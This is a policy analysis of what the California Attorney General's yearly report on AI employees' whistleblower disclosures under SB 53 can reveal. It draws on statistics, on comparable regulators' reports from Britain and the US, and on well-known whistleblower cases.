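With so few disclosures, even a fall to zero may not be statistically significant. A drop from three to zero has a p-value of 0.25, and a drop to zero is significant only if the earlier count was at least six.

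The test also misses most real changes. If the true rate doubled from three disclosures a year to six, comparing one year with the next would show a significant rise only about 9% of the time. Lawmakers would need roughly eight years of counts before the doubling and eight years after to have an 80% chance of detecting it. By then the technology and probably the law would have changed several times.

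All of this assumes employees act independently. If colleagues disclose together, a rise from three to twelve could come from one team, and a p-value of 0.035 would exaggerate the evidence for a change across the industry. One company could also dominate the total. In ASIC's survey, 13 of the 134 companies received nearly 74% of the disclosures, though differences in company size must explain part of this concentration.

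### What else moves the count

The annual report covers disclosures, and their number may not match the number of violations. Five members of a safety team might each disclose the same gap in monitoring, and one employee might document a dozen violations in a single disclosure. Colleagues who only heard about an event can also add to the count, because SB 53 requires reasonable cause but not firsthand knowledge. The office would be unwise to discard these secondhand accounts. Welch and his coauthor found that managers were 48% more likely to substantiate secondhand reports to company hotlines than firsthand ones. Welch suggested that direct witnesses may be too afraid to speak or may send in more trivial complaints.

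Many disclosures will also be wrong, or impossible to prove. Companies in the Australian survey substantiated an average of 24% of the disclosures that qualified for legal protection. If the same rate applied to three disclosures to the Attorney General, the chance that none was substantiated would be 0.76³, or 44%. The rate for AI could be much higher, because covered employees are specialists in the risks they would describe. The rate also depends on how hard the investigators try. Companies whose investigations took less than three weeks on average substantiated 15%, while slower companies substantiated between 26% and 33%.

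SB 53 makes one kind of honest mistake especially likely. Companies' reports of critical safety incidents to OES are closed to the public, so an employee may reasonably believe that the company never filed one when it did. LawAI thinks this gives companies a reason to tell staff when they file, to avoid unnecessary disclosures to the Attorney General. The Attorney General's office can settle such a case by asking OES, but unless the annual report separates allegations from findings, its readers won't be able to tell the mistake from a real violation.

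Some disclosures will warn of a catastrophic risk without alleging any violation. An increase in such warnings might be the most alarming news in the annual report, but it would not be evidence of noncompliance. If the report combines these warnings with alleged violations in a single total, readers can't tell how many there were of each.

Changes in awareness of a reporting system can affect the number of reports more than changes in the behavior being reported. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns et al., 2015) examines a national system in England that encourages staff to report anything that harmed a patient or could have done so. Acute hospitals filed 66,931 reports between 2003 and 2005, when the system was new, and over a million in a single year by 2013. The number grew because more staff started to use the system, not because hospitals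 became vastly more dangerous. If the AI hotline follows the same course on a tiny scale, reports will rise in its early years whatever developers do.

Events outside the industry can also affect the number of disclosures. Welch and Stubben (2020), in *Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing*, ask whether sexual harassment claims surged during the #MeToo movement in 2017 because there was more harassment or because people were more willing to speak about it. They think willingness is the likelier cause of the wider rise in whistleblowing. But according to *Whistleblowing* (2026), a summary for corporate lawyers of data from the hotline company NAVEX, past periods of economic uncertainty often reduced reporting because employees didn't want to draw attention to themselves. Layoffs at an AI company could therefore reduce the number of disclosures in a year when cuts to its safety staff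 made violations more likely.

The last complication is how quickly the Attorney General's office reviews disclosures, and it is the only one the office controls. Suppose four disclosures arrive each year. If a newly hired team reviews two in 2026, then the two left over and all four new ones in 2027, the count triples although employees behaved the same way in both years. Companies in the Australian survey took an average of 49 days to finish an investigation. If the Attorney General's office worked at that speed and counted only finished investigations, most disclosures that arrived after mid-November would be counted in the following year's report. NAVEX's *2026 Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Executive Summary and Regional Data Highlights* (2026) shows that companies took longer to resolve cases in 2025 as the volume of reports reached a record, so a surge in disclosures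 could also delay when they are counted.

### Does a high count mean trouble?

The best-known evidence against the common assumption that more complaints mean more wrongdoing comes from Welch and Stephen Stubben of the University of Utah. In 2018 NAVEX gave them access to more than 2 million internal reports by employees of over 1,000 publicly traded American companies. The reports covered subjects such as accounting, harassment, workplace safety and theft, but the researchers saw no names or text. They measured how actively each company's employees used its reporting system, partly by the number of reports, and compared this with the company's later lawsuits and settlements.

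Companies with more reports faced slightly fewer lawsuits, the opposite of what we would expect if reports simply tracked problems. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarized an early version of the study, based on over 900 company systems. An increase in use of one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread between companies) was associated with 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits in the following year and 8.9% less paid in settlements. Over three years the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%. Stubben and Welch concluded that every company has problems, and that reports help managers deal with them before they reach a court.

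The difference in lawsuits is modest, about one fewer after a year for a company with 25 pending. The study can't show that the reports prevented lawsuits. Companies whose employees used the system more were already more profitable, and in a smaller sample they were better governed, so good management could explain both the reports and the fewer lawsuits. The study controlled for size and industry, but good management is harder to measure. NAVEX, which supplied the data, sells hotline services and benefits from the conclusion that companies should welcome more reports.

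Hospital data support only half of their argument. Howell and colleagues compared reporting rates across English hospital trusts in 2011 and found practically no correlation with mortality (−0.01) or with patients' ratings of their care (0.09). Reporting was somewhat higher where staff felt that the hospital encouraged it (0.26) and lower where they felt that the hospital punished people involved in incidents (−0.18). So reporting rates weakly reflected openness but didn't identify the safer hospitals, and Howell and colleagues advised against using them to judge safety. Their evidence on lawsuits is inconsistent. The abstract links more reporting to fewer claims, whereas the regressions showed no significant link for reports overall and a positive one for reports of harm.

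*Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire*, a 2023 article in the *Journal of Business Economics*, describes a laboratory test of reporting systems in which misconduct was punished mildly and hesitantly, as the article considers usual in practice. It warns that a reporting system can create a false impression of compliance in a company where misconduct is common. Laboratory subjects have much less at stake than employees, but the warning applies to SB 53 because a yearly report may reassure lawmakers simply by existing.

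These studies all concern reports that stay inside an organization or a profession, but the Attorney General hears from people who have gone to the state. External complaints about company wrongdoing may indicate the opposite. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019) examines lawsuits under the False Claims Act, a federal law that rewards people who expose fraud against the government. Whistleblowers first raised the matter internally in only half of the cases. They were less likely to do so at companies with weaker governance, which were also less likely to investigate and more likely to retaliate.

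A large number of internal complaints at a frontier developer could therefore be a good sign, while several disclosures to the Attorney General about the same developer could mean that its internal process doesn't work. The evidence for the second claim is weaker. Stubben and Welch didn't find that companies with active internal systems generate either more or fewer complaints to regulators. Only 30% of the False Claims Act cases ended in a settlement, possibly because, as Heese and colleagues note, the promise of money attracts many baseless claims. SB 53 offers no reward, so this problem should be smaller in California.

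A rise in disclosures across the industry probably reflects employees' trust in the Attorney General's office more than developers' conduct, because employees who see the office act on disclosures have a reason to make more of them. A lawmaker who treated every rise as a failure of the law would be penalizing the office for earning that trust.

### One confirmed case against a hundred counted ones

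A yearly report that only counts disclosures doesn't show how much wrongdoing each one exposed. Such a report would have counted one disclosure when Bradley Birkenfeld, a UBS banker in Switzerland who helped wealthy Americans hide assets, contacted the US authorities in May 2007. His disclosure led to a settlement in which UBS agreed to pay $780 million, and the bank and the Swiss government agreed to hand over the names of thousands of Americans suspected of tax evasion. This account comes from *Does Whistleblowing Work?* by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a law firm that represents whistleblowers and so has a reason to choose a dramatic success.

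A single disclosure could also establish a pattern under SB 53, without any statistics. Suppose a developer's framework requires a safety test, and an employee gives the Attorney General a manager's written instruction to skip it for every model update that year. If the office confirms that the instruction is genuine and that staff followed it for several updates, it has proof of repeated breaches of the same duty by one developer, which meets the definition of a pattern.

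With a hundred unverified disclosures, lawmakers could also be confident that at least one developer was breaking the law or running serious risks. At the Australian substantiation rate, about 24 would be confirmed, and the chance that all hundred were wrong would be negligible. But lawmakers couldn't tell from the number alone which rule to change, and the public couldn't tell whether one company was responsible or all of them.

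One confirmed case is much weaker evidence of how common violations are. If each violation has a 5% chance of disclosure, the best estimate is 20 violations. But the 95% confidence interval for the expected number of disclosures runs from about 0.03 to 5.6, which corresponds to anywhere from one violation to about 110. The 5% figure is also a guess, and at a 30% chance of disclosure the best estimate would be three violations. The disclosed case may not be typical either, since employees are more likely to take risks over serious violations than over minor ones.

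### The facts that would reveal a pattern

In the invented year used earlier to illustrate privacy risks, nine disclosures included four about breaches of a framework, three from employees of Developer A and one from an employee of Developer B. Suppose that A's three employees all describe the same skipped test for biological weapons risk, and that B's employee describes a similar skipped test. A reader could infer more with each fact the annual report added:

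| Fact added | What a reader could infer |
|---|---|
| Nine disclosures | Some employees are worried, perhaps about dangers that break no rule |
| Four allege a breach of a framework | Employees suspect violations, but may all be describing one event |
| The four describe two events | There may have been two breaches |
| Both events involve skipped safety tests | The breaches may concern the same duty |
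| They happened at two developers | If confirmed, the problem affects more than one company |
| The office confirmed both | Two developers breached the same duty, which is a pattern |

The outcome is the most important of these facts, because without it a reader would have to guess whether both allegations were true. If each independently had a 24% chance of being true, both would be true only about 6% of the time. Even at 50% each, the apparent pattern would be real only a quarter of the time. If the office had confirmed one breach and was still investigating the other, the accurate description would be one violation and one suspected violation.

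"Unsubstantiated" also needs explaining, because it can mean that the office disproved an allegation, found too little evidence either way, or lacked the staff to investigate. Only the first clears the developer of the allegation, so a reader who saw five unsubstantiated allegations about the same duty would want to know which had happened before dismissing them.

The number of developers involved is most useful alongside the number that owed the duty. Two out of three would be a failure by most of the industry, while two out of ten might not be. Without a public register of developers, the Attorney General's office would have to work out for itself how many owed the duty. The report can give the number of developers involved without naming them, though a company may still recognize itself.

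The outcome of a disclosure will often be known only after the annual report that first counts it. The office could review an employee's allegation in November 2026, include it in the report due on 1 January 2027, and confirm the breach the following summer. The next report covers newer reviews, so it wouldn't clearly have to mention the result, though the Act doesn't forbid the Attorney General from adding it. Without that update, the confirmed violation would appear in the official record only as one of the disclosures in the previous year's total.

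## What do comparable reports elsewhere contain, and have they changed any law?

Regulators in Britain and the United States publish yearly reports on what whistleblowers tell them, and these reports contain much more than SB 53 requires in the Attorney General's report. None of the four reports compared here is known to have led to a new law. At least one of the regulators uses its counts to decide which sites to examine more closely, which it can do without new legislation.

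The four reports come from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms behave; the Bank of England, which supervises banks and insurers; the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees reactors and other users of radioactive material; and the SEC.

### Who requires the reports

British law lets workers take concerns to a "prescribed person", usually a regulator on an official list, and keep their protection against dismissal. Since April 2017, *The Prescribed Persons (Reports on Disclosures of Information) Regulations 2017* have required nearly all of these bodies to publish a report each year. They must publish it within six months of the end of March, on their website or in another way that brings it to the public's attention.

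The regulations also require each body to report how many qualifying disclosures it received from workers and on how many it decided to take further action. It must summarize that action, explain how the disclosures affected its work, and describe its functions and objectives. SB 53 requires only "anonymized and aggregated information", so a single number might satisfy it but would fall well short of the British requirements.

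Congress required the SEC's report in the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law that also created rewards for whistleblowers. Of the four reports, it is the most like the Attorney General's, because the agency writes it for a legislature. But Congress was mainly interested in the rewards, and much of the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) explains how the agency sets them, why it refuses them and how much money remains in the fund that pays them ($318.5 million).

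The NRC produces its report under an internal directive that tells an agency official to analyze trends in allegations each year for the agency's senior manager. The agency could presumably end the series by changing the directive. Yet the NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2024* is the most detailed of the four, perhaps because its main readers have to decide which plants to inspect.

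Under Article 27 of the European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive, each member state must send the European Commission yearly figures on the reports its authorities received, the investigations and proceedings that followed, and their outcomes. Where known, the figures should include the financial damage and the money recovered. The duty covers only statistics available centrally, so a country whose regulators each keep their own records may have little to send.

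### What the totals count

| | FCA | Bank of England | NRC | SEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2025 to March 2026 | April 2025 to March 2026 | Calendar year 2024 | Year to September 2025 |
| Volume | 1,375 reports | 271 disclosures | 261 allegations | About 27,000 tips |
| Categories | Ten most common allegations | None by subject | Thirteen main areas for reactors | Chosen by the whistleblower |
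| Names the organization? | No | No | Yes, for reactors and fuel facilities | No |
| Low counts | Smallest outcome count is 24 | Prints counts as low as two | Prints them for large sites, withholds them for small ones | Gives rounded totals and percentages |
| Outcomes | For every case closed | For every protected disclosure, including unfinished ones | Share substantiated, with detail on selected plants | Only through rewards |

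The two British regulators report under the same regulations but count different things. The FCA's *Prescribed Persons Annual Report 2025/26* (2026) covers every case that went through its whistleblowing process, whether or not the law protects the person who raised it. The Bank of England's *Prescribed Persons (Reports on Disclosures of Information) Regulations 2017* (2026) separates 257 protected disclosures from 14 others. Of the 14, seven came from people who didn't meet the definition of a whistleblower or didn't see themselves as one, five concerned matters outside the Bank's remit, and two concerned firms it doesn't regulate.

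The two totals also overlap heavily. Of the Bank's 257 protected disclosures, the FCA passed on 176, whistleblowers sent 35 to both regulators, and the Bank forwarded 30 to the FCA. Only 16 stayed with the Bank alone. Adding the two regulators' totals would probably count more than 200 disclosures twice. The same could happen in California, on a much smaller scale, if an employee told both the Attorney General and OES about the same incident and a reader added the two agencies' yearly figures.

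A change in counting rules can affect the reported totals more than any change in what workers do. Grant Thornton's *Understanding the Effectiveness of the Whistleblowing Framework in Great Britain* (2025), a study for the British government, counted 193,260 disclosures in the prescribed persons' reports for the five years to March 2022. The tax authority, the health and social care regulator, and the Pensions Regulator accounted for most of them. The next year the Pensions Regulator changed its policy on what to report, and its figure fell by 99.9%.

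Another regulator told Grant Thornton that its figure dropped significantly when it stopped counting disclosures that didn't qualify under the law. Grant Thornton warned readers to be cautious with the data because the reports were sometimes incomplete and used terms inconsistently. It still concluded that disclosures were trending upward, assuming these flaws had stayed the same throughout the five years. One body's choice of definition can add or remove thousands of cases, so the conclusion depends heavily on that assumption.

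Two people sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips the SEC received in fiscal 2025, and the same two had sent more than 14,000 the year before. According to Phillips & Cohen, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, the SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal 2024, so the total rose by 8%. Excluding those two people's tips, it rose from about 11,000 to about 15,000, or by more than a third.

The Attorney General will have the same problem on a smaller scale. If the office receives about one qualifying disclosure a year, a single employee who writes three times could account for the whole total. Counting people as well as communications would solve this, but the office can't always tell whether two anonymous reports came from the same person.

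Many of the NRC's "allegations" don't come from whistleblowers. The agency's definition covers any unestablished claim of impropriety or inadequacy, and it also logs suspicions of deliberate wrongdoing from its own inspectors and from company managers acting officially. Managers supplied 48% of the wrongdoing concerns in 2024. To judge whether workers at a plant feel free to speak, the NRC therefore uses a narrower count of current and former employees, contractors and anonymous sources, which it calls onsite sources.

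A single communication can also contain several complaints. The FCA's 1,375 reports contained 4,375 allegations, an average of just over three each. At American reactors, the number of allegations was flat in 2024, but the number of separate concerns within them fell by 11%.

### Categories that shift

The FCA replaced its list of allegation types in January 2026 to make the types clearer and more detailed. Its report therefore lists the ten most common allegations separately for April to December and for January to March, and readers can't safely compare the two lists or combine them to cover the whole year.

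The choice of categories can also change which problem appears largest. In the NRC's data, discrimination, meaning punishing a worker for raising safety concerns, was the largest single category in 2024, and wrongdoing was second. But the NRC's database records falsification, and counterfeit or suspect items, separately from other wrongdoing. When the agency combined these categories, wrongdoing moved into first place.

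The SEC lets whistleblowers choose the category of their tips. In fiscal 2025, 28% of tips alleged market manipulation and 27% alleged fraud in the sale of securities. The agency doesn't present these figures as findings.

None of the three reports fully links its subject categories to results. Finance Magnates' *FCA Takes Significant Action in 56 Whistleblowing Cases, Up Sevenfold*, a trade press article on the FCA's quarterly figures, notes that they don't show which kinds of concern led to enforcement. Consumer protection rules were the most common subject of allegations that quarter (197 of 886), but those allegations may have led to few of the serious cases or to most of them.

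### Naming the organization

The British regulations forbid a prescribed person to include in its report anything that would identify the worker, the employer or anyone else the disclosure is about. SB 53 has no explicit rule against identifying the employer.

The two financial regulators work around the ban by describing cases without names. In one of the Bank of England's examples, a whistleblower reported that a firm had inflated its profits from new business, and that senior managers were complicit and pressed staff to go along. The Bank used the information to target its supervision, and raised the profit reporting with the firm and its external auditors.

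The Bank of England can probably describe a firm that inflated its profits without outsiders guessing which one it was, because its Prudential Regulation Authority supervises around 1,300 firms. A similar description of a frontier developer would be much easier to trace, because there are so few of them.

Readers can sometimes get more detail through a freedom of information request. The trade publication Professional Adviser used one to get a breakdown by sector of the cases the FCA opened in 2024–25. Retail lending had 241, retail banking 236 and retail investments 205, according to Frost, in *FCA whistleblowing*. In California, the records exemption for covered employees' disclosures would make such detail much harder to get.

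Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) publishes its whistleblowing figures in its general annual report and accounts. In *Prescribed persons reports on disclosures of information regulations* (2020), its answer to an information request, ONR said that these reports met its legal duty as far as it could report while protecting whistleblowers' confidentiality and identity.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes the number of allegations about each named reactor site. In 2024, onsite sources made 20 allegations about the Saint Lucie plant in Florida, 11 about Quad Cities in Illinois, and one each about more than a dozen other sites. If the commission had suppressed every count below 11, as a health agency might, the table would have shown counts for only two of the more than 50 operating sites listed.

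Yet the NRC withholds allegation counts for most companies that hold licenses for radioactive materials, and for individual contractors and vendors. It says that because the materials companies have few allegations and small workforces, publishing the counts would make it easier for an employer to identify the source. It gives similar reasons for contractors and vendors.

In practice, the NRC gives more weight to the size of the workforce than to the size of the count. A count of one is acceptable at a reactor with 800 workers, because any of them could have called the agency, but at a company with a dozen it risks identifying the caller.

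Frontier developers employ far more people than a small materials company, but each may have only a few dozen covered employees. By the NRC's reasoning, publishing a count for each named developer would reveal too much unless the company had a large safety staff. The NRC's long table of named plants is therefore weaker support for naming AI companies than it first appears.

The NRC's figures also don't show whether publishing the named counts has harmed anyone. Discrimination was the most common type of concern in 2024, but plant workers could face retaliation for many reasons.

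The California State Auditor investigates whistleblower complaints about state agencies and publishes accounts of substantiated cases that name the department but keep the complainant's identity confidential. However, state departments are large, and the auditor publishes after an investigation, whereas the Attorney General's annual report covers disclosures that the office has only reviewed.

### What happened to the disclosures

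The FCA gives an outcome for each of the 1,252 cases it closed in 2025–26:

| Outcome | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Significant action, such as enforcement or restricting a firm's permissions | 59 | 5% |
| Other action to reduce harm, such as a visit or a request for information | 464 | 37% |
| Informed the FCA's work, without direct action | 662 | 53% |
| Recorded for future reference | 43 | 3% |
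| Other, including duplicates and matters outside its remit | 24 | 2% |

The FCA can therefore report that 42% of its closed cases led to direct action, which is more useful than the number of reports received. But the middle category is so broad that it might include both information that changed an investigator's mind and information that nobody used. The FCA also decides for itself which category each case belongs in.

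The outcome categories can produce misleading headlines. Finance Magnates found that the FCA took significant action in 56 cases in one quarter, seven times as many as in the comparison period. But significant and lesser action together made up 43.0% of closed cases, slightly less than the 44.3% of a year earlier, so much of the rise may reflect cases moving from the lesser category to the significant one.

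The Bank of England's figures include disclosures it hasn't finished assessing. Of its 257 protected disclosures, 17 helped supervisors manage a potential risk, 94 provided intelligence to keep for later, 57 were of low value, and 89 were still under assessment. Excluding those 89, about 10% helped supervisors manage a risk. The FCA's rate is about four times as high, but the two regulators define their categories differently and share most of the same cases, so the gap doesn't measure their relative effectiveness.

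Reporting the 89 cases as unfinished is a good model for an office that starts its work late in the year, because readers who see that a third of the disclosures are still open won't mistake them for false alarms.

The NRC reports how often it substantiates allegations. In 2024 it substantiated 18% of concerns about reactors, compared with a five-year average of about 22%, and 39% of concerns about materials companies, though some of those concerns were still open. It also updates tables every month that list only companies with substantiated allegations and companies where it took regulatory action as a result.

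The NRC's discrimination figures show that a complaint can also end up unsubstantiated because the employee withdraws it. By the end of April 2025, the NRC had confirmed none of the discrimination complaints from 2024, but most of those that warranted an investigation were still open. In 83% of the closed complaints that met the legal threshold, the employee had been offered mediation or an investigation and withdrew before the agency reached a conclusion. Employees may withdraw because they settled with the employer, found another job or lost patience, none of which means that the complaint was false.

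Of the four, the SEC's report gives the least information on outcomes relative to its large number of tips. It doesn't state how many tips led to an investigation. It reports that the agency awarded more than $60 million to 48 people in connection with 31 enforcement actions. The dollar total was down about three-quarters from the year before, when, according to Phillips & Cohen, the SEC awarded over $255 million to 47 people, including about $98 million split between two of them.

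Rewards are also an incomplete measure of success. In one case, the SEC credited a whistleblower with substantially advancing an investigation but paid no reward because it hadn't collected any money by its final order. SB 53 offers no rewards, so the Attorney General couldn't measure outcomes this way, but the office could report how many disclosures led to an investigation or a lawsuit.

### Counts that led to an inspection

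The best evidence that yearly figures can change anything comes from the NRC's work on individual plants. The agency compares each site's onsite allegations with the median for operating reactors, which was three in 2024. Because bigger sites generate more allegations, the threshold for a closer look is 2.25 times the median for a site with one reactor, 3 times for two and 4.5 times for three.

Saint Lucie and Quad Cities each have two reactors, so with a median of three their threshold was nine. Both exceeded it, Saint Lucie with 20 (up from 4 in 2023) and Quad Cities with 11 (up from 3).

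The two reviews came to opposite conclusions. At Saint Lucie, ten of the concerns were about a "chilling effect", the NRC's term for a perception that management discourages people from raising safety problems. A team led by a safety culture assessor interviewed about 75 people in the operations department and found that most operators wouldn't raise a nuclear safety concern through their chain of command because of how senior managers had behaved. At Quad Cities, inspectors spoke to 179 people and judged the working environment adequate.

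One of the two alarms was therefore justified, at least on whether workers felt free to speak, which is a respectable result for a simple rule. But the rule needs more than 50 comparable sites to produce a median, and enough allegations at each for 20 to stand out from three. The Attorney General couldn't use a similar rule with only a handful of frontier developers and perhaps one disclosure a year among them.

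The timing also weakens the case for yearly reports. NRC inspectors returned to Saint Lucie in December 2024 to check whether the company had fixed the problems, months before the agency could publish its report on that year. The allegations themselves probably prompted the action, which the report later recorded.

Allegations then fell. The NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received*, which uses a slightly wider count, shows 21 for Saint Lucie in 2024, 3 in 2025 and 2 in the first half of 2026. Another inspection in March 2025 found no new problems with the safety culture, which suggests that allegations fell because conditions had improved, not because workers had given up on the agency.

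### The search for a law

The reporting duty Parliament created has been in force since 2017, long enough for its effects to show. According to Grant Thornton, it was meant to increase public confidence in how regulators handle disclosures and to provide information on the issues whistleblowers raise. The stated aims did not include changing the law.

The British government used the reports as evidence when it reviewed the whistleblowing framework. Grant Thornton analyzed five years of them, along with 67 pieces of literature, 35 interviews and six focus groups. Its discussion of the yearly figures describes their growth and flaws but doesn't mention any inquiry, rule or statute that they prompted. The study did not reach an overall conclusion on whether the framework works, and warned that its sources leaned toward people with bad experiences.

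This is weak evidence that the reports have had no effect. Grant Thornton assessed whistleblowing law as a whole and didn't try to trace the influence of each regulator's figures on legislation. A regulator might also have used its figures in private conversations with ministers. The FCA says it discussed possible changes in the law with Parliament over the past year, but doesn't say whether its figures played a role.

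The study's suggestions for reform came from its literature and participants. The suggestions included a legal duty on employers to have reasonable procedures for handling concerns, a central body to receive them, and more prescribed persons for sectors that lack one. Participants had to point out the missing regulators because the yearly reports, which come only from existing bodies, could hardly have revealed them.

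Another likely reason for the lack of legislation is that these regulators seldom need it. When a whistleblower's information raises doubts about a bank, the FCA can order an independent review, restrict the bank's permissions or take enforcement action. California's Attorney General has far fewer options under SB 53, because the office cannot sue over a danger that breaks no rule. A disclosure of such a danger is a stronger reason to change the law than most disclosures the FCA receives.

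### Millstone

The Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut is the case most likely to show that whistleblower figures can lead to reform. In the mid-1990s George Galatis, an engineer at the plant's owner, objected to the way the company moved fuel into a storage pool during refueling. He went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and Time magazine put his story on its cover in March 1996. By the end of that month all three reactors had shut down, and one never reopened. In October the NRC ordered the company to bring in an outside organization to oversee its handling of employees' concerns.

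Galatis's part in this is well supported, although the NRC also had the results of its own inspections. A named engineer's specific technical complaint drew attention to the plant and led to enforcement against one company under existing powers, so the case doesn't show what yearly summaries can achieve. It isn't usually credited with producing a new federal statute.

The NRC's online list of its *Allegations Annual Reports* begins with fiscal 1999, after the Millstone scandal. This order also suggests that any causal link ran from the scandal to the reports, though it can't prove it. Millstone's recent figures are unremarkable, with one to three allegations in each year from 2022 to 2025.

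### Laws that followed a named whistleblower

Named people with documents have a better record, but some of the claims made for them are too strong.

Edward Snowden's leak is the clearest case of a disclosure changing the law. In June 2013 Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, gave journalists a secret court order that made the phone company Verizon hand over records of its customers' calls in bulk. Two years later Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended that kind of bulk collection. Most people couldn't have objected to the program before the leak because they didn't know about it, and the law dealt with the same practice that the document revealed. It also helped that the provision the government relied on was about to expire, which forced Congress to vote, and that a federal appeals court had just ruled that the provision didn't authorize the program.

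In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave thousands of internal documents to American regulators and the Wall Street Journal, and then testified to lawmakers in the United States, Britain and the European Parliament. She may have strengthened the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act or made them easier to pass, but she can't have started them, though people often credit her with both. The European Commission had proposed the first in December 2020, and the British government had published a draft of the second in May 2021, months before she went public. In the United States, where her testimony received the most attention, Congress passed no comparable law in the three years that followed.

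The evidence that a disclosure changed the law is weakest for Sherron Watkins, the Enron vice president who warned the company's chairman about its accounting in August 2001. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened the rules on corporate accounts, in July 2002, but it had ample reason to act without her. Enron had already gone bankrupt when her memo became public, and the telecommunications company WorldCom admitted to billions of dollars in false accounting a few weeks before the vote. Her example may still have contributed to one part of the Act, its protections for employees who expose fraud.

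In each of these cases, lawmakers could read a document, check it, and question the person who had provided it or the officials accused in it. A yearly total doesn't let them check the allegations or question anyone involved. The British regulators' anonymous case descriptions are a little more useful because they describe the wrongdoing, but legislators would still have to rely on the regulator's account.

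These examples are also a biased sample, because people remember the whistleblowers whose disclosures led to something. Four former AI insiders from OpenAI, Google and Meta testified by name to a US Senate committee in September 2024 about the dangers of AI and the pressures on those who speak up. More than a year later, the San Francisco Public Press still described an absence of federal AI regulation.

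None of the best-known whistleblowers would have added to a count like California's. Snowden was a contractor who went to journalists, Haugen had left her company before she went public, and Watkins wrote to her own chairman.

### Is there an equivalent for AI elsewhere?

No public body in New York, Illinois or the European Union is known to publish a yearly summary of what employees of AI companies have disclosed to it.

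New York nearly copied California's SB 53. In 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the text of the state's RAISE Act, a frontier AI safety law, with wording taken almost entirely from SB 53. The Public Press reports that the bill's sponsors resisted, and that the state will rely on its existing whistleblower law to protect AI employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

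That law protects workers in every industry and has no equivalent of SB 53's catastrophic risk threshold, so it could cover warnings about smaller dangers. But because it wasn't written for AI, it doesn't require anyone to count AI disclosures separately. The state attorney general's office, which has invited AI workers to use its secure portal, could publish a figure voluntarily. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). California's first annual report is due the same day.

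The European Union's AI Office, which supervises the most general AI models under the EU's AI Act, has opened the whistleblowing channel that Ganz and Koch thought might attract American insiders. The Whistleblower Directive requires member states to supply statistics, but the AI Office is part of the European Commission, so reports sent straight to it appear to fall outside that requirement. The office could still publish its own count.

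Britain has long had yearly whistleblowing reports, but AI has no obvious place in them. Grant Thornton's interviewees said that the technology sector has no regulator of its own, and so no dedicated prescribed person. A safety researcher at a London AI laboratory could take a concern to a regulator with a related remit, such as data protection, if the concern fell within that remit. The regulator would then count it in its own total, so readers could not tell that it was about AI.

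## How could the report lead to new law, and what has moved California so far?

SB 53 doesn't require the governor to reply to the annual report or a committee to discuss it, so the report can lead to a new law only if somebody chooses to use it. That could happen through a committee hearing, a bill that the Attorney General sponsors, a lawsuit that reveals a gap in the law, or a power in SB 53 to forward individual disclosures. The Attorney General's office took the lawsuit route before the first annual report was due, suing OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the behavior of its AI agents.

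### Hearings and sponsored bills

Any legislative committee can call officials from the Attorney General's office to explain the annual report. The officials might say more in testimony than in the report, because SB 53's exclusions limit what the office may put in the report and don't mention testimony. Other privacy laws would still bind them, and they would have good reason to be careful about sources. But the most useful questions don't involve anyone's identity, such as whether the office had reviewed everything it received or had heard of a danger it had no power to stop.

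A hearing can also lead to more funding. The Legislature has to pass a budget by 15 June each year, and it could use that budget to pay for more reviewers without changing SB 53.

The Attorney General can propose a law more directly. In California, an outside organization or state official can sponsor a bill by drafting or promoting it, while a legislator introduces it. In October 2025 Newsom signed several bills that Attorney General Rob Bonta had sponsored, including one on warning labels for social media. Bonta's office supported the labels by citing research that teenagers who spend more than three hours a day on social media face double the risk of poor mental health. It also cited its pending lawsuits against Meta and TikTok, so it didn't need a court victory to persuade legislators.

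The Attorney General's office has read the disclosures in full, so it could also sponsor a bill to fix a problem that employees had described, and cite the annual report to show that the problem exists. But nobody else could check the evidence, and a company that opposed the bill could point out that the office had written the report, had decided what to leave out and would gain new powers if the bill passed.

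### Forwarding a disclosure

Lawmakers would learn far more from reading a single disclosure than from a count of disclosures. Section 22757.13(e) allows the Attorney General and OES to send covered employees' disclosures and reports of critical safety incidents to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. It sets no deadline or minimum level of seriousness, and it doesn't require removing names. A committee that received a disclosure could compare it with the developer's frontier AI framework and question the company about it.

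The statute uses the word "may", so a legislator can request a disclosure under this power but can't demand one. The annual report could show legislators what to request. If it mentioned a disclosure about a danger that broke no rule, for example, a committee chair could ask for that disclosure, which the chair wouldn't otherwise know about. This may be the most practical use of the annual report, but the report would have to include slightly more than a total.

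Forwarding a disclosure is riskier for the employee than summarizing it, since the office doesn't have to weigh confidentiality before sending it. A records request could also expose a forwarded disclosure. SB 53 exempts disclosures from the California Public Records Act, but that act doesn't govern the Legislature's own files. Those fall under the Legislative Open Records Act, which has its own exemptions. One of these would probably cover a forwarded disclosure, but SB 53 doesn't guarantee it.

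The subdivision also lets OES forward covered employees' disclosures, even though SB 53 doesn't list OES among the bodies that employees can safely tell. The drafters may have expected the two offices to share files.

### The report in the 2027 calendar

The first annual report is due on New Year's Day 2027, three days before the governor elected in November 2026 takes office. Newsom has served the two terms that the state constitution allows. The Attorney General's current term also ends on 4 January, so Bonta's office is responsible for the first report, and whoever holds the next term is responsible for the four due from 2028 to 2031. If the first report is a week late, it will go to a governor who had no part in signing the law.

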